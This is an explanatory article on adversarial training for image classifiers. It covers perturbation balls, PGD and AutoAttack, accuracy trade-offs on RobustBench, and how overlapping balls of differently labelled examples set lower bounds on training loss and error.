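# Overlapping perturbation balls in adversarial training: label conflicts between nearby examples and their effect on accuracy

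## Adversarial training and the perturbation ball

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its input. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail on nearly all of them once an attacker adjusts the pixels, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training generates these adjusted images, called adversarial examples, while the classifier is learning and trains it to label them correctly. The method works to a degree, but the resulting classifier usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images than a normally trained one. Researchers have proposed several causes for this loss of accuracy, including that the method can require two different labels for the same image.

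### Probabilities, labels and loss

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numerical scores z₁, …, z_K, one per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

which are all positive and sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The training label has the same format. A one-hot label puts probability 1 on the class that the annotator chose and 0 on every other class, while a soft label spreads probability over several classes.

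Cross-entropy loss, −Σ q_k log p_k, measures the mismatch between a label q and the predicted probabilities p. With a one-hot label, only the term for the correct class y remains, so the loss is −log p_y.

Suppose a classifier gives an image the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the label is cat, the loss is −log 0.665 ≈ 0.41 (natural logarithm). For the same output, the loss is about 1.41 if the label is dog and about 2.41 if it is frog. The loss approaches zero only as the probability of the labelled class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a confident wrong answer has a very large loss.

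### The ball around an example

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and adding it to the image x gives the perturbed image x + δ. A norm, written ‖δ‖, assigns the perturbation a size. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs within that distance:

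$$B(x,\varepsilon) = \{\,x' : \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Most papers use one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single colour value, so a limit of ε applies to each value separately and the "ball" is a cube. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and its ball is round.

The most common radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 on the original scale. For example, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128, while every other value changes independently within its own range.

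The usual ℓ2 radius on the same dataset is 0.5, which permits a different set of changes. An attacker could change one colour value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps out of 255 each. Both a radius and a statement that two examples are "close" therefore mean little unless the norm is specified.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each example with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

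$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here f_θ is the classifier, L is the cross-entropy loss, and E is the average over examples x with labels y. The inner maximum represents an attacker looking for the perturbation that hurts the classifier most. The trainer then chooses θ to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. If the trainer could reduce the objective to nearly zero, no allowed perturbation of a training example would change its predicted label. Almost a decade later, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) starts from the same objective, with the ℓ∞ norm and a radius of 8/255.

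Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). The name is slightly misleading, because the search climbs towards higher loss. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph with the label "dog" and the settings of Mądry and colleagues, a radius of 8 colour steps and seven moves of 2 steps each. The search begins at a random point in the ball around the photograph. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of the 3,072 colour values, the direction of change that raises the loss. It then moves every value by 2 steps in that direction. If a value has strayed more than 8 steps from the original, the search sets it back to the limit; this is the projection. In symbols, one move is

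$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} L(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big),$$

where α is the size of the move and Π is the projection back into the ball.

After the seventh move the algorithm has an image on which the current classifier does badly, and it treats this image as an ordinary training example. It computes the loss against the label "dog", takes the gradient with respect to the weights this time, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It then repeats the search on the next batch of photographs, against the changed classifier. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training iteration with a ten-move search at nine times that of a normal one.

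Adversarial training gives the perturbed image the same label as the original photograph, without checking whether the image still shows a dog or whether another training example lies nearby. The method therefore assumes that one label is correct for the entire ball.

To test how well PGD finds the worst point in the ball, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest, and they took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They justified the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth losses, a descent step using the gradient at the worst point in the ball lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, but the adversarial training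 loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the unperturbed example to a penalty on the largest difference between the classifier's output on that example and its output elsewhere in the ball. The penalty does not involve the label. A tunable weight sets how much robustness counts against accuracy on ordinary images.

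### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and radius. An example misclassified without an attack counts as an error in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues express the same relation in terms of errors. Robust error is the sum of natural error, which is the share of clean examples misclassified, and boundary error, which is the share classified correctly but lying within ε of the decision boundary.

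A successful attack proves that a classifier fails on an example, but when an attack finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack sets that bound too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the problem with PGD to two design choices. PGD uses a fixed step size, and its results depend heavily on choosing that size well. It also tries to maximize the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the classifier is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged but can make the computed gradient round to exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

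Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises cross-entropy;
- a second such version with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An example counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One CIFAR-10 defence from 2019 had 79.67% accuracy under the first attack alone and 40.22% under the full set. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a reduction of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The reduction is usually smaller for models that rely on plain adversarial training, but it is not negligible. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025)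 reports 51.31% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack for the same training method at 8/255.

AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, which sometimes lower the score. For example, MeanSparse, which adds a component to an already robust network, scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a gradient attack that works around that component.

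### How much accuracy adversarial training costs

As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. A normally trained network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the leading network has a natural error of 6.32% and a boundary error of about 20%, so most of its failures under attack are on images that it labels correctly when they are unperturbed.

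The gap in clean accuracy between those two networks is only about one point, but the comparison favors adversarial training. The robust network is much larger, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images. For a fairer comparison, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, matched 184 of the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and looked up their clean accuracy. The table shows the averages, with the last column in percentage points.

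| Dataset, norm and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean clean-accuracy gap to matched normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 |

CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its standard radius is half as large. About half of Bunzel's matches are approximate, because nobody has published a result for a normally trained network with the exact architecture. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 is 7.92 points and the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96. The ImageNet matches were all exact. The normal networks' scores also come from published papers and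 model collections with their own training recipes, so some of each gap may be unrelated to adversarial training.

The averages also pool models from 2018 to 2024, and the newer ones do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best normal classifier of any architecture. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.94%, 13.06 points below the best normal classifier. Adversarial training currently seems to lower clean accuracy by between one and eight points on CIFAR-10, depending on the comparison, and by more on datasets with many classes.

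On ImageNet, the accuracy of adversarially trained models depends heavily on the network. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four such models, tested on a sample of 1,000 validation images at 4/255 (an attacker may change each colour value by up to four steps out of 255). The weakest, a ResNet-101, has 71.0% clean accuracy and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest, the much larger Swin-L, has 79.7% and 62.3%. Even Swin-L therefore loses more than 17 points under attack.

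The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy has improved a great deal since then, and adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy by less, at least for very large networks trained on hundreds of millions of extra images.

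The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the radius. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that clean accuracy declined as the radius grew when models were trained on full datasets. With very few training examples the effect could reverse, most visibly on the MNIST handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy. A larger radius both strengthens the attacker and enlarges every ball, which makes overlaps more likely.

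If two training examples of different classes are at most 2ε apart, their perturbation balls share at least one input. The training objective requires the classifier to give that input both examples' labels. No classifier can assign full probability to both, so some training loss remains no matter how large the network is or how long it trains.

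## What happens where balls of different classes meet

The balls around two examples overlap if the distance between the examples, in the same norm as the radius ε, is at most 2ε, because the midpoint is then within ε of both. At any larger distance, no input is within ε of both. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) applied this test to real images in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, where they compared the distance between every pair of images from two classes with 2ε.

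If d is above 2ε, the balls don't overlap and there is no conflict. If d is above ε and at most 2ε, the balls overlap, but neither contains the other example. If d is at most ε, the conflict is more severe because each example lies inside the other's ball.

### Three distances on a line

Suppose each input is a single number and the radius is ε = 1. One training example is a dog at 0 and the other is a cat at d.

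| Distance d | Ball around the dog | Ball around the cat | Shared inputs | Centres among the shared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 | none | none |
| 1.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 | none |
| 0.8 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 1 | both |

At d = 3, a classifier labels both balls correctly if it switches from "dog" to "cat" anywhere between 1 and 2. Its confidence in those labels can be close to 1, so the training loss can approach zero.

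When d = 1.5, an input at 0.7 is a permitted perturbation of both examples. Adversarial training labels it "dog" when the search starts from the dog and "cat" when it starts from the cat. The unperturbed examples, at 0 and 1.5, lie outside the overlap.

At d = 0.8, the unperturbed cat is a permitted perturbation of the dog, and vice versa. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example with points of different classes at (1, 1) and (2, 1) and an ℓ2 radius of 1. A classifier can make one of these points robust only by misclassifying the other. Any radius below half the smallest distance between examples avoids the problem, but training then ignores all larger perturbations.

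At exactly d = 2, the balls touch at a single point. The balls here include their surfaces, so this is enough for a conflict. Some theoretical work, including *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026), excludes the surfaces, so touching balls do not conflict.

A very simple classifier shows how training responds to these distances. Let its probability for "dog" fall along the line in a smooth step centred on the midpoint between the examples:

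$$p_{\text{dog}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(x-d/2)}}.$$

The number k sets the steepness. At k = 0 the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere, and a large k makes the change abrupt. For any positive k, the worst perturbation of the dog moves it as far as possible towards the cat, to position 1. The worst perturbation of the cat moves it to d − 1. By symmetry, both have the same loss:

$$\log\big(1+e^{k(1-d/2)}\big).$$

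When the dog and the cat are d = 3 apart and each can move by up to ε = 1, the worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5k)), where k is the steepness of the step. This shrinks towards zero as k grows, so training produces a sharp and correct boundary. At d = 1.5 the loss is log(1 + e^(0.25k)), which grows with k. The perturbed dog at 1 has moved past the perturbed cat at 0.5, so any step that classifies the original examples correctly increases the loss, and the best choice is k = 0. The exponent changes sign exactly at d = 2ε.

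With k = 0, the classifier no longer distinguishes the dog from the cat, even at positions 0 and 1.5, where the labels don't conflict. A more flexible classifier could be flat between 0.5 and 1 and steep on either side, but the loss from the shared inputs would remain.

### The lowest loss for two examples

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) defines an example's correct-classification probability as the lowest probability that the classifier gives to the right class anywhere in the example's ball. If this probability is q_dog for the dog and q_cat for the cat, the dog's worst-case cross-entropy loss is −log q_dog.

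Suppose that the input x′ lies in both balls. By definition, q_dog is at most the probability of "dog" at x′, and q_cat is at most the probability of "cat" at x′. The probabilities at any one input cannot add up to more than 1, so

$$q_{\text{dog}} + q_{\text{cat}} \le 1.$$

This argument needs only one shared input and applies to every classifier, whatever its size or training. Adding classes does not resolve the conflict, since any probability assigned to "frog" leaves less for the other two classes.

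Now let the dog have weight p in the training loss and the cat weight 1 − p. The adversarial loss of the pair is

$$L = -p\log q_{\text{dog}} - (1-p)\log q_{\text{cat}}.$$

Raising either probability lowers the loss, so the best classifier uses the full amount available and sets q_cat = 1 − q_dog. Differentiating with respect to q_dog gives

$$-\frac{p}{q_{\text{dog}}} + \frac{1-p}{1-q_{\text{dog}}} = 0,$$

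with the solution q_dog = p. The lowest loss is therefore reached when the guaranteed probabilities equal the weights, and its value is

$$L_{\min} = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

With equal weights, both guaranteed probabilities are 0.5 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. A classifier that always gives each of the two classes a probability of 0.5 has the same loss. Unequal weights lower the minimum loss, to about 0.611 for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and about 0.325 for 0.9 and 0.1.

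Two different images that each appear once in the training set have equal weights. Unequal weights can come from duplicate images, or from one cat whose ball overlaps the balls of nine dogs that conflict with nothing else. The loss for that group is lowest when the guaranteed probability is 0.9 for each dog and 0.1 for the cat. Bhagoji and colleagues extend the calculation to whole datasets of two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows that with more classes, the result also depends on whether three balls share one input or only overlap in pairs.

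### What the conflict does to clean accuracy

The minimum completely determines the classifier's output on the shared inputs. At each of them, the probability of "dog" must be at least p and the probability of "cat" at least 1 − p. These bounds sum to 1, so the probabilities must equal them. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best classifier outputs exactly 70% dog and 30% cat throughout the shared region. In the rest of the dog's ball, it only has to keep the probability of "dog" at 0.7 or more, and in the rest of the cat's ball, the probability of "cat" at 0.3 or more.

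When the balls overlap but neither contains the other's centre, this leaves the predictions at both centres unconstrained. At d = 1.5, one classifier could assign "dog" a probability of 70% everywhere. Another could assign "dog" 99% at 0 and 70% between 0.5 and 1, then assign "cat" 99% at 1.5. Both have an adversarial loss of 0.611. The constant classifier gets the unperturbed cat wrong, so its clean accuracy is 70% when the examples are weighted as they are in the loss. The other classifier gets both examples right.

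The adversarial loss is the same for both solutions, because raising the confidence at a centre has no effect once the highest loss in the ball is in the shared region. Overlap therefore guarantees high training loss but does not by itself guarantee clean errors. Which solution a network reaches depends on other factors, such as how sharply its output can change between 1 and 1.5. The simple step classifier could not make that change while staying flat in the shared region, so it could not distinguish the classes at all.

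Near a tie, the loss is also a very weak indicator of accuracy. With equal weights, a classifier that outputs 51% dog everywhere gets every unperturbed cat wrong. Its loss is about 0.6933, compared with a minimum of 0.6931.

Robust accuracy can even fall to zero in such a situation. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) discusses an example from Meunier and colleagues in which both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. The classifier leans very slightly towards one class everywhere except at the exact centre, where it leans slightly towards the other. An attacker can move any example to the centre or away from it within the ε limit, and so can always produce a wrong prediction, even though the cross-entropy loss can be as close to ln 2 as one likes. Predicting a single class everywhere would give 50% robust accuracy.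 Frank considers the example fairly atypical. For continuous data, this kind of failure occurs only when the most robust classifier is not essentially unique.

When each ball contains the other's centre, the classifier can no longer fit the two unperturbed examples separately. At d = 0.8, both are among the shared inputs, so at the lowest loss both receive 70% dog and 30% cat. The classifier then labels the heavier example, the dog, correctly under every allowed perturbation, but misclassifies the cat even without an attack. The same holds for predicted labels alone: if every input in the dog's ball is labelled "dog", so is the cat inside it.

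Labels can conflict even when the image of another class inside a ball is not in the training set. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a valid image of another class. A classifier that is robust at x beyond this radius must mislabel that image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) had already made this argument for CIFAR-10, with the example of a bird whose ball contains deer that appear only at test time. Training loss can then be low even though the conflict lowers clean test accuracy.

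### Why clean examples in the batch may not help

The adversarial loss does not depend on the centre of a ball when another input in the ball has a higher loss, so one remedy is to train on a mixture of perturbed and unperturbed examples. For the step classifier with equal weights, an equal mixture helps exactly when d is above ε. The unperturbed examples add a loss of log(1 + e^(−kd/2)), which falls as the steepness k increases. The slope of the combined loss at k = 0 is then (ε − d)/2, which is negative only when d exceeds ε. At d = 1.5, the best k is about 1.8 and the classifier gives each unperturbed example a probability of about 80% for its own class, while at d = 0.8 the best k remains zero.

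Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, prove the corresponding failure for a classifier that can choose any output at each input. Their problem has only two inputs. In the earlier example's terms, the input at 0 is always a dog and the input at ε is always a cat. Dogs make up a share p₀ of the data. The position determines the class, so the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can reach, is zero. Yet the classifier with the lowest adversarial loss has an error rate of min(p₀, 1 − p₀).

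To derive this, let a be the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" at position 0, and let b be the same difference at position ε. Softmax turns these into losses. At position 0, the label "dog" has a loss of log(1 + e^a) and the label "cat" has a loss of log(1 + e^(−a)), with b in place of a at position ε. Each ball contains both positions, so the attacker can present either example at either one:

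$$L(a,b) = p_0\max\{\log(1+e^{a}),\log(1+e^{b})\} + (1-p_0)\max\{\log(1+e^{-a}),\log(1+e^{-b})\}.$$

The larger of a and b determines the dog's loss, and the smaller determines the cat's. If the two differ, raising the smaller one to match the larger lowers the cat's loss and leaves the dog's unchanged. At the optimum they must therefore be equal. Calling the common value t gives

$$L(t) = p_0\log(1+e^{t}) + (1-p_0)\log(1+e^{-t}),$$

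$$L'(t) = \frac{e^{t}}{1+e^{t}} - (1-p_0).$$

The derivative is zero at t = log((1 − p₀)/p₀), where the predicted probability of "dog" is p₀ at both positions. This matches the earlier result, with p₀ as the weight. If p₀ = 0.7, then t is about −0.85 and the classifier predicts "dog" with 70% confidence at both positions. It misclassifies every cat, so its error rate is 30%. If p₀ is below one half, it misclassifies every dog instead. The other inputs in the full balls do not change this optimum, because a classifier can use the same t everywhere without increasing the loss.

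Now suppose that half of each batch is clean. One might expect the clean half to push a down and b up until both predictions are right. The clean loss is

$$p_0\log(1+e^{a}) + (1-p_0)\log(1+e^{-b}).$$

If a is larger than b, the predictions lean the wrong way relative to each other, and bringing the two values together lowers both losses. If a is at most b, the adversarial loss is p₀ log(1 + e^b) + (1 − p₀) log(1 + e^(−a)). Adding the clean loss and collecting the terms for each position gives

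$$L(a) + L(b),$$

where L is the one-variable function from above. Each part has its minimum at the same t as before. The classifier still outputs a probability of p₀ for "dog" at both positions, and its error is still min(p₀, 1 − p₀).

Both positions receive the same mixture of labels, so position no longer carries any information about the label. At position 0, the clean half of the batch supplies dogs with weight p₀, and the perturbed half supplies cats that the attacker has moved there, with weight 1 − p₀. At position ε, the clean half supplies cats with weight 1 − p₀, and the perturbed half supplies dogs with weight p₀.

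The clean predictions become correct once a large enough share of the batch is clean. If that share is w, the label weights at position 0 are wp₀ for "dog" and (1 − w)(1 − p₀) for "cat". At position ε, they are w(1 − p₀) for "cat" and (1 − w)p₀ for "dog". The correct label has the larger weight at both positions only if w is greater than both p₀ and 1 − p₀. With p₀ = 0.7, more than 70% of the batch must be clean.

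A classifier that labels both unperturbed examples correctly has no robustness, because an attacker can make it misclassify either one by moving it to the other's position. For p₀ = 0.7, the classifier can have either 70% clean and 70% robust accuracy, or 100% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues avoid the clean errors by giving perturbed examples a target label that becomes less confident with distance from the original.

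The two-point problem is an extreme case because every example lies where balls of different classes overlap. Morris and colleagues bound how far the decision boundary can move when two classes have continuous distributions and the classifier can take any shape. They compare the classifier with the lowest robust error to the Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate on unperturbed inputs. Under conditions on the distributions, the boundary moves by at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Clean accuracy therefore suffers only in a strip along the boundary, and the loss depends on how many examples fall in it.

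This bound is reassuring in low dimensions but less informative for images. Its constant can grow with the number of dimensions, and the version for finite datasets needs a sample size that grows exponentially with that number. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. The bound also applies to the error rate under attack, while the networks train on cross-entropy.

### How the norm changes the answer

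The argument so far holds in any norm, but two images can conflict in one norm and not in another. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change, so the ℓ∞ balls of two images are disjoint whenever one colour value differs by more than 2ε, even if the images are otherwise identical.

At a radius of 8/255, the balls around two images cannot overlap if the images differ by 17 or more colour steps in any one colour channel of any pixel. For example, if one image has a red value of 120 at some pixel and the other has 137, the attacker can move the first to anything from 112 to 128 and the second to anything from 129 to 145, so no perturbed version of one image can equal a perturbed version of the other. If the second value were 136, the ranges would meet at 128, and the balls would overlap provided that no other value differed by more than 16 steps.

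In the ℓ2 norm, changing one value adds little to the distance, but many small changes add up. The table compares four pairs of CIFAR-10-sized images at the two standard radii, with distances measured on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Difference between the images | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ∞ balls, radius 8/255 | ℓ2 distance | ℓ2 balls, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value differs by 17 steps | 0.067 | disjoint | 0.067 | containment |
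| One value differs by 200 steps | 0.784 | disjoint | 0.784 | overlap |
| All 3,072 values differ by 4 steps | 0.016 | containment | 0.87 | overlap |
| All 3,072 values differ by 15 steps | 0.059 | overlap | 3.26 | disjoint |

In the first and last rows, the balls overlap in one norm but not the other. For the pair that differs in one value by 17 steps, the ℓ∞ balls are disjoint, so a classifier could be right on both by checking whether that value is at most 128 or at least 129. However, training may not find this rule, and a rule that depends on one step in one colour value is unlikely to be useful on new images.

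Natural photographs of different objects almost always differ strongly in at least one pixel, so ℓ∞ conflicts between them should be rare at small radii. At a radius of 0.5, every pair conflicts because a uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every possible image. Bhagoji and colleagues found in 2019 that, for two CIFAR-10 classes, conflicts raised the lowest possible error above zero only beyond a radius of 0.2, more than six times the standard radius.

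Neither the ℓ2 nor the ℓ∞ norm measures whether two images show the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. With random noise of the same size, the photograph still showed the goldfinch. They also turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. Such an edit can put two images far apart in ℓ∞, since one strongly changed pixel is enough. But an attacker who may change any 20 pixels by any amount can turn one image into the other.

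A claim that balls overlap needs to specify the norm, the radius and the images it covers. Balaji and colleagues argue that the ℓ∞ balls of CIFAR-10 images overlap at 8/255, but the deer images in their example are not training images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that, apart from a handful of very noisy examples, differently labelled images in four standard datasets are more than 2ε apart in ℓ∞ at the usual radii ε, so their balls do not overlap.

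## The lowest loss any classifier can reach

When the balls of two examples from different classes overlap, the examples' guaranteed probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. In a full dataset, one image may conflict with several others, which have conflicts of their own, and all these limits apply at once. A conflict graph records these conflicts, with one vertex for each training example and an edge between any two examples of different classes whose balls overlap. The graph determines the lowest training loss that any classifier can reach at a given radius. If that loss is zero, conflicting labels cannot explain a network's failure to fit its training data.

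### From balls to a linear program

Examples of the same class never conflict, however close they are. So with two classes, A and B, every edge connects an A example to a B example, which makes the graph bipartite.

Each example i has a weight p_i in the training loss and a guaranteed probability q_i, which is the lowest probability the classifier assigns to the correct class anywhere in the example's ball. If an edge connects i and j, then q_i + q_j ≤ 1.

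Every classifier has to satisfy these limits. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues proved the converse for two classes: for any values between 0 and 1 that satisfy the limit on every edge, some classifier guarantees all of them. At each input, this classifier gives A a probability equal to the largest q value among the A examples whose balls contain that input, or zero if there are none, and gives the rest to B. Each A example i therefore gets at least q_i for its own class everywhere in its ball. At any input in the ball of a B example j, the probability of A is either zero, which leaves 1 for B, or q_i for some A example i whose ball also contains the input. In the second case the two examples conflict, so q_i is at most 1 − q_j, which leaves at least q_j for B.

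This turns a search over all possible classifiers into a search over one number per example. For the error rate under attack, the search is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear:

$$\max_q \sum_i p_i q_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le 1,\qquad q_i+q_j\le 1 \text{ for every edge } (i,j).$$

The maximum is the best possible robust accuracy on the training set, and the minimum error is 1 minus that value. q_i is the chance of a correct answer if the classifier draws its label at random from its output probabilities. For cross-entropy loss, the constraints stay the same, but the objective is to minimize −Σ p_i log q_i.

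### The minimum error for two classes

A deterministic classifier is either right throughout an example's ball or wrong somewhere in it, so each q_i is 1 or 0. Two conflicting examples cannot both have q_i = 1, so the classifier must fail on at least one end of every edge. Conversely, if a set of examples touches every edge, the remaining examples have no conflicts with each other, and a classifier can be right on all of them. The minimum error is therefore the weight of the lightest set that touches every edge, called a minimum vertex cover.

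The linear program also allows fractions such as q_i = 1/2, but with two classes they do not lower the error. Given any solution, suppose we draw a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then keep each A example with q_i > t and each B example with q_j > 1 − t. Two conflicting examples cannot both be kept, because their values would add up to more than 1. Each example is kept with probability q_i, so the total weight kept equals, on average, the objective of the original solution. At least one threshold must keep at least that much weight, and it yields a solution made up of zeros and ones.

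When all examples have equal weight, the size of the smallest cover is simple to calculate from a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of edges in which no two share an example. Each edge in the matching needs at least one failed example, and no example belongs to two of these edges, so there are at least as many failures as edges in the matching. In a bipartite graph, the smallest cover contains exactly as many examples as the maximum matching has edges, by the König–Egerváry theorem.

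In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues derived the minimum error from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution of mass onto another. This version also covers continuous distributions. The mass of class A has to move onto class B, and a move between two examples costs 0 if their balls overlap and 1 if they do not. Free moves connect examples that an attacker can make indistinguishable. When the classes have equal total weight and the cheapest plan costs C,

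$$\text{minimum error} = \frac{1-C}{2}.$$

If each class has k equally weighted examples and the largest matching has M edges, a share M/k of the mass moves at zero cost. The total cost is therefore C = 1 − M/k, and the minimum error is M/(2k). For example, if each class has 2,000 images and the largest matching has 100 edges, every classifier fails on at least 100 of the 4,000 images, or 2.5%.

### A graph worked by hand

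Suppose that one example, A, conflicts with two examples of another class, B₁ and B₂, and that each of the three has weight 1/3. A alone touches both edges, so the minimum error is 1/3. Matching gives the same answer, since both edges end at A and a matching can contain only one of them. The best classifier makes an error in A's ball and classifies every point in the balls of B₁ and B₂ correctly.

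Under cross-entropy, the best classifier guarantees every example a nonzero probability, because a guaranteed probability of zero has infinite loss. The same limit applies to both B examples, so they act like one example with weight 2/3. As in the two-example case, the guaranteed probabilities at the optimum equal the weights, 1/3 for A and 2/3 for each B example, and the loss is about 0.637.

If a classifier with these probabilities always predicts the likelier class in the shared regions, it fails only on A, so its error is also 1/3. Bhagoji and colleagues note that, with two classes, rounding the cross-entropy optimum gives the minimum error in general, as long as all examples with a probability of exactly 1/2 go to the same class. Drawing labels at random from the probabilities would give a higher error, 4/9 in this example.

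The minimum error depends on the examples' weights as well as on the edges between them. If each class has a total weight of 1/2, A has weight 1/2 and each B example has weight 1/4. All of A's mass can then move to B₁ and B₂ at zero transport cost, so the minimum error rises to 1/2.

In larger graphs, the cross-entropy optimum divides the examples into groups. Each example's guaranteed probability equals its class's share of its group's weight. The 2021 paper gives an algorithm that finds the groups by repeated splitting. It starts with all examples in one group and searches for a subset without internal conflicts. It multiplies the weight of the A examples in the subset by the weight of the B examples in it, then does the same for the examples left out. If the subset's product is larger, the group splits in two. One new group contains the A examples inside the subset and the B examples outside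 it, and the other contains the rest. A group is final when no subset passes this test.

Adding an example A₂ that conflicts with nothing produces a split. All four examples now have a weight of 1/4. A₂, B₁ and B₂ have no conflicts with each other, and A₂'s weight times the combined weight of B₁ and B₂ is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The corresponding product for the remaining examples is zero because only A is left. The algorithm puts A₂ in its own group, with a guaranteed probability of 1, and the other three examples keep their values of 1/3 and 2/3.

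In tests on CIFAR-10, this algorithm was up to 3,000 times faster than a general-purpose solver, which took more than 10,000 seconds at any ℓ2 radius above 5.6.

### Three or more classes

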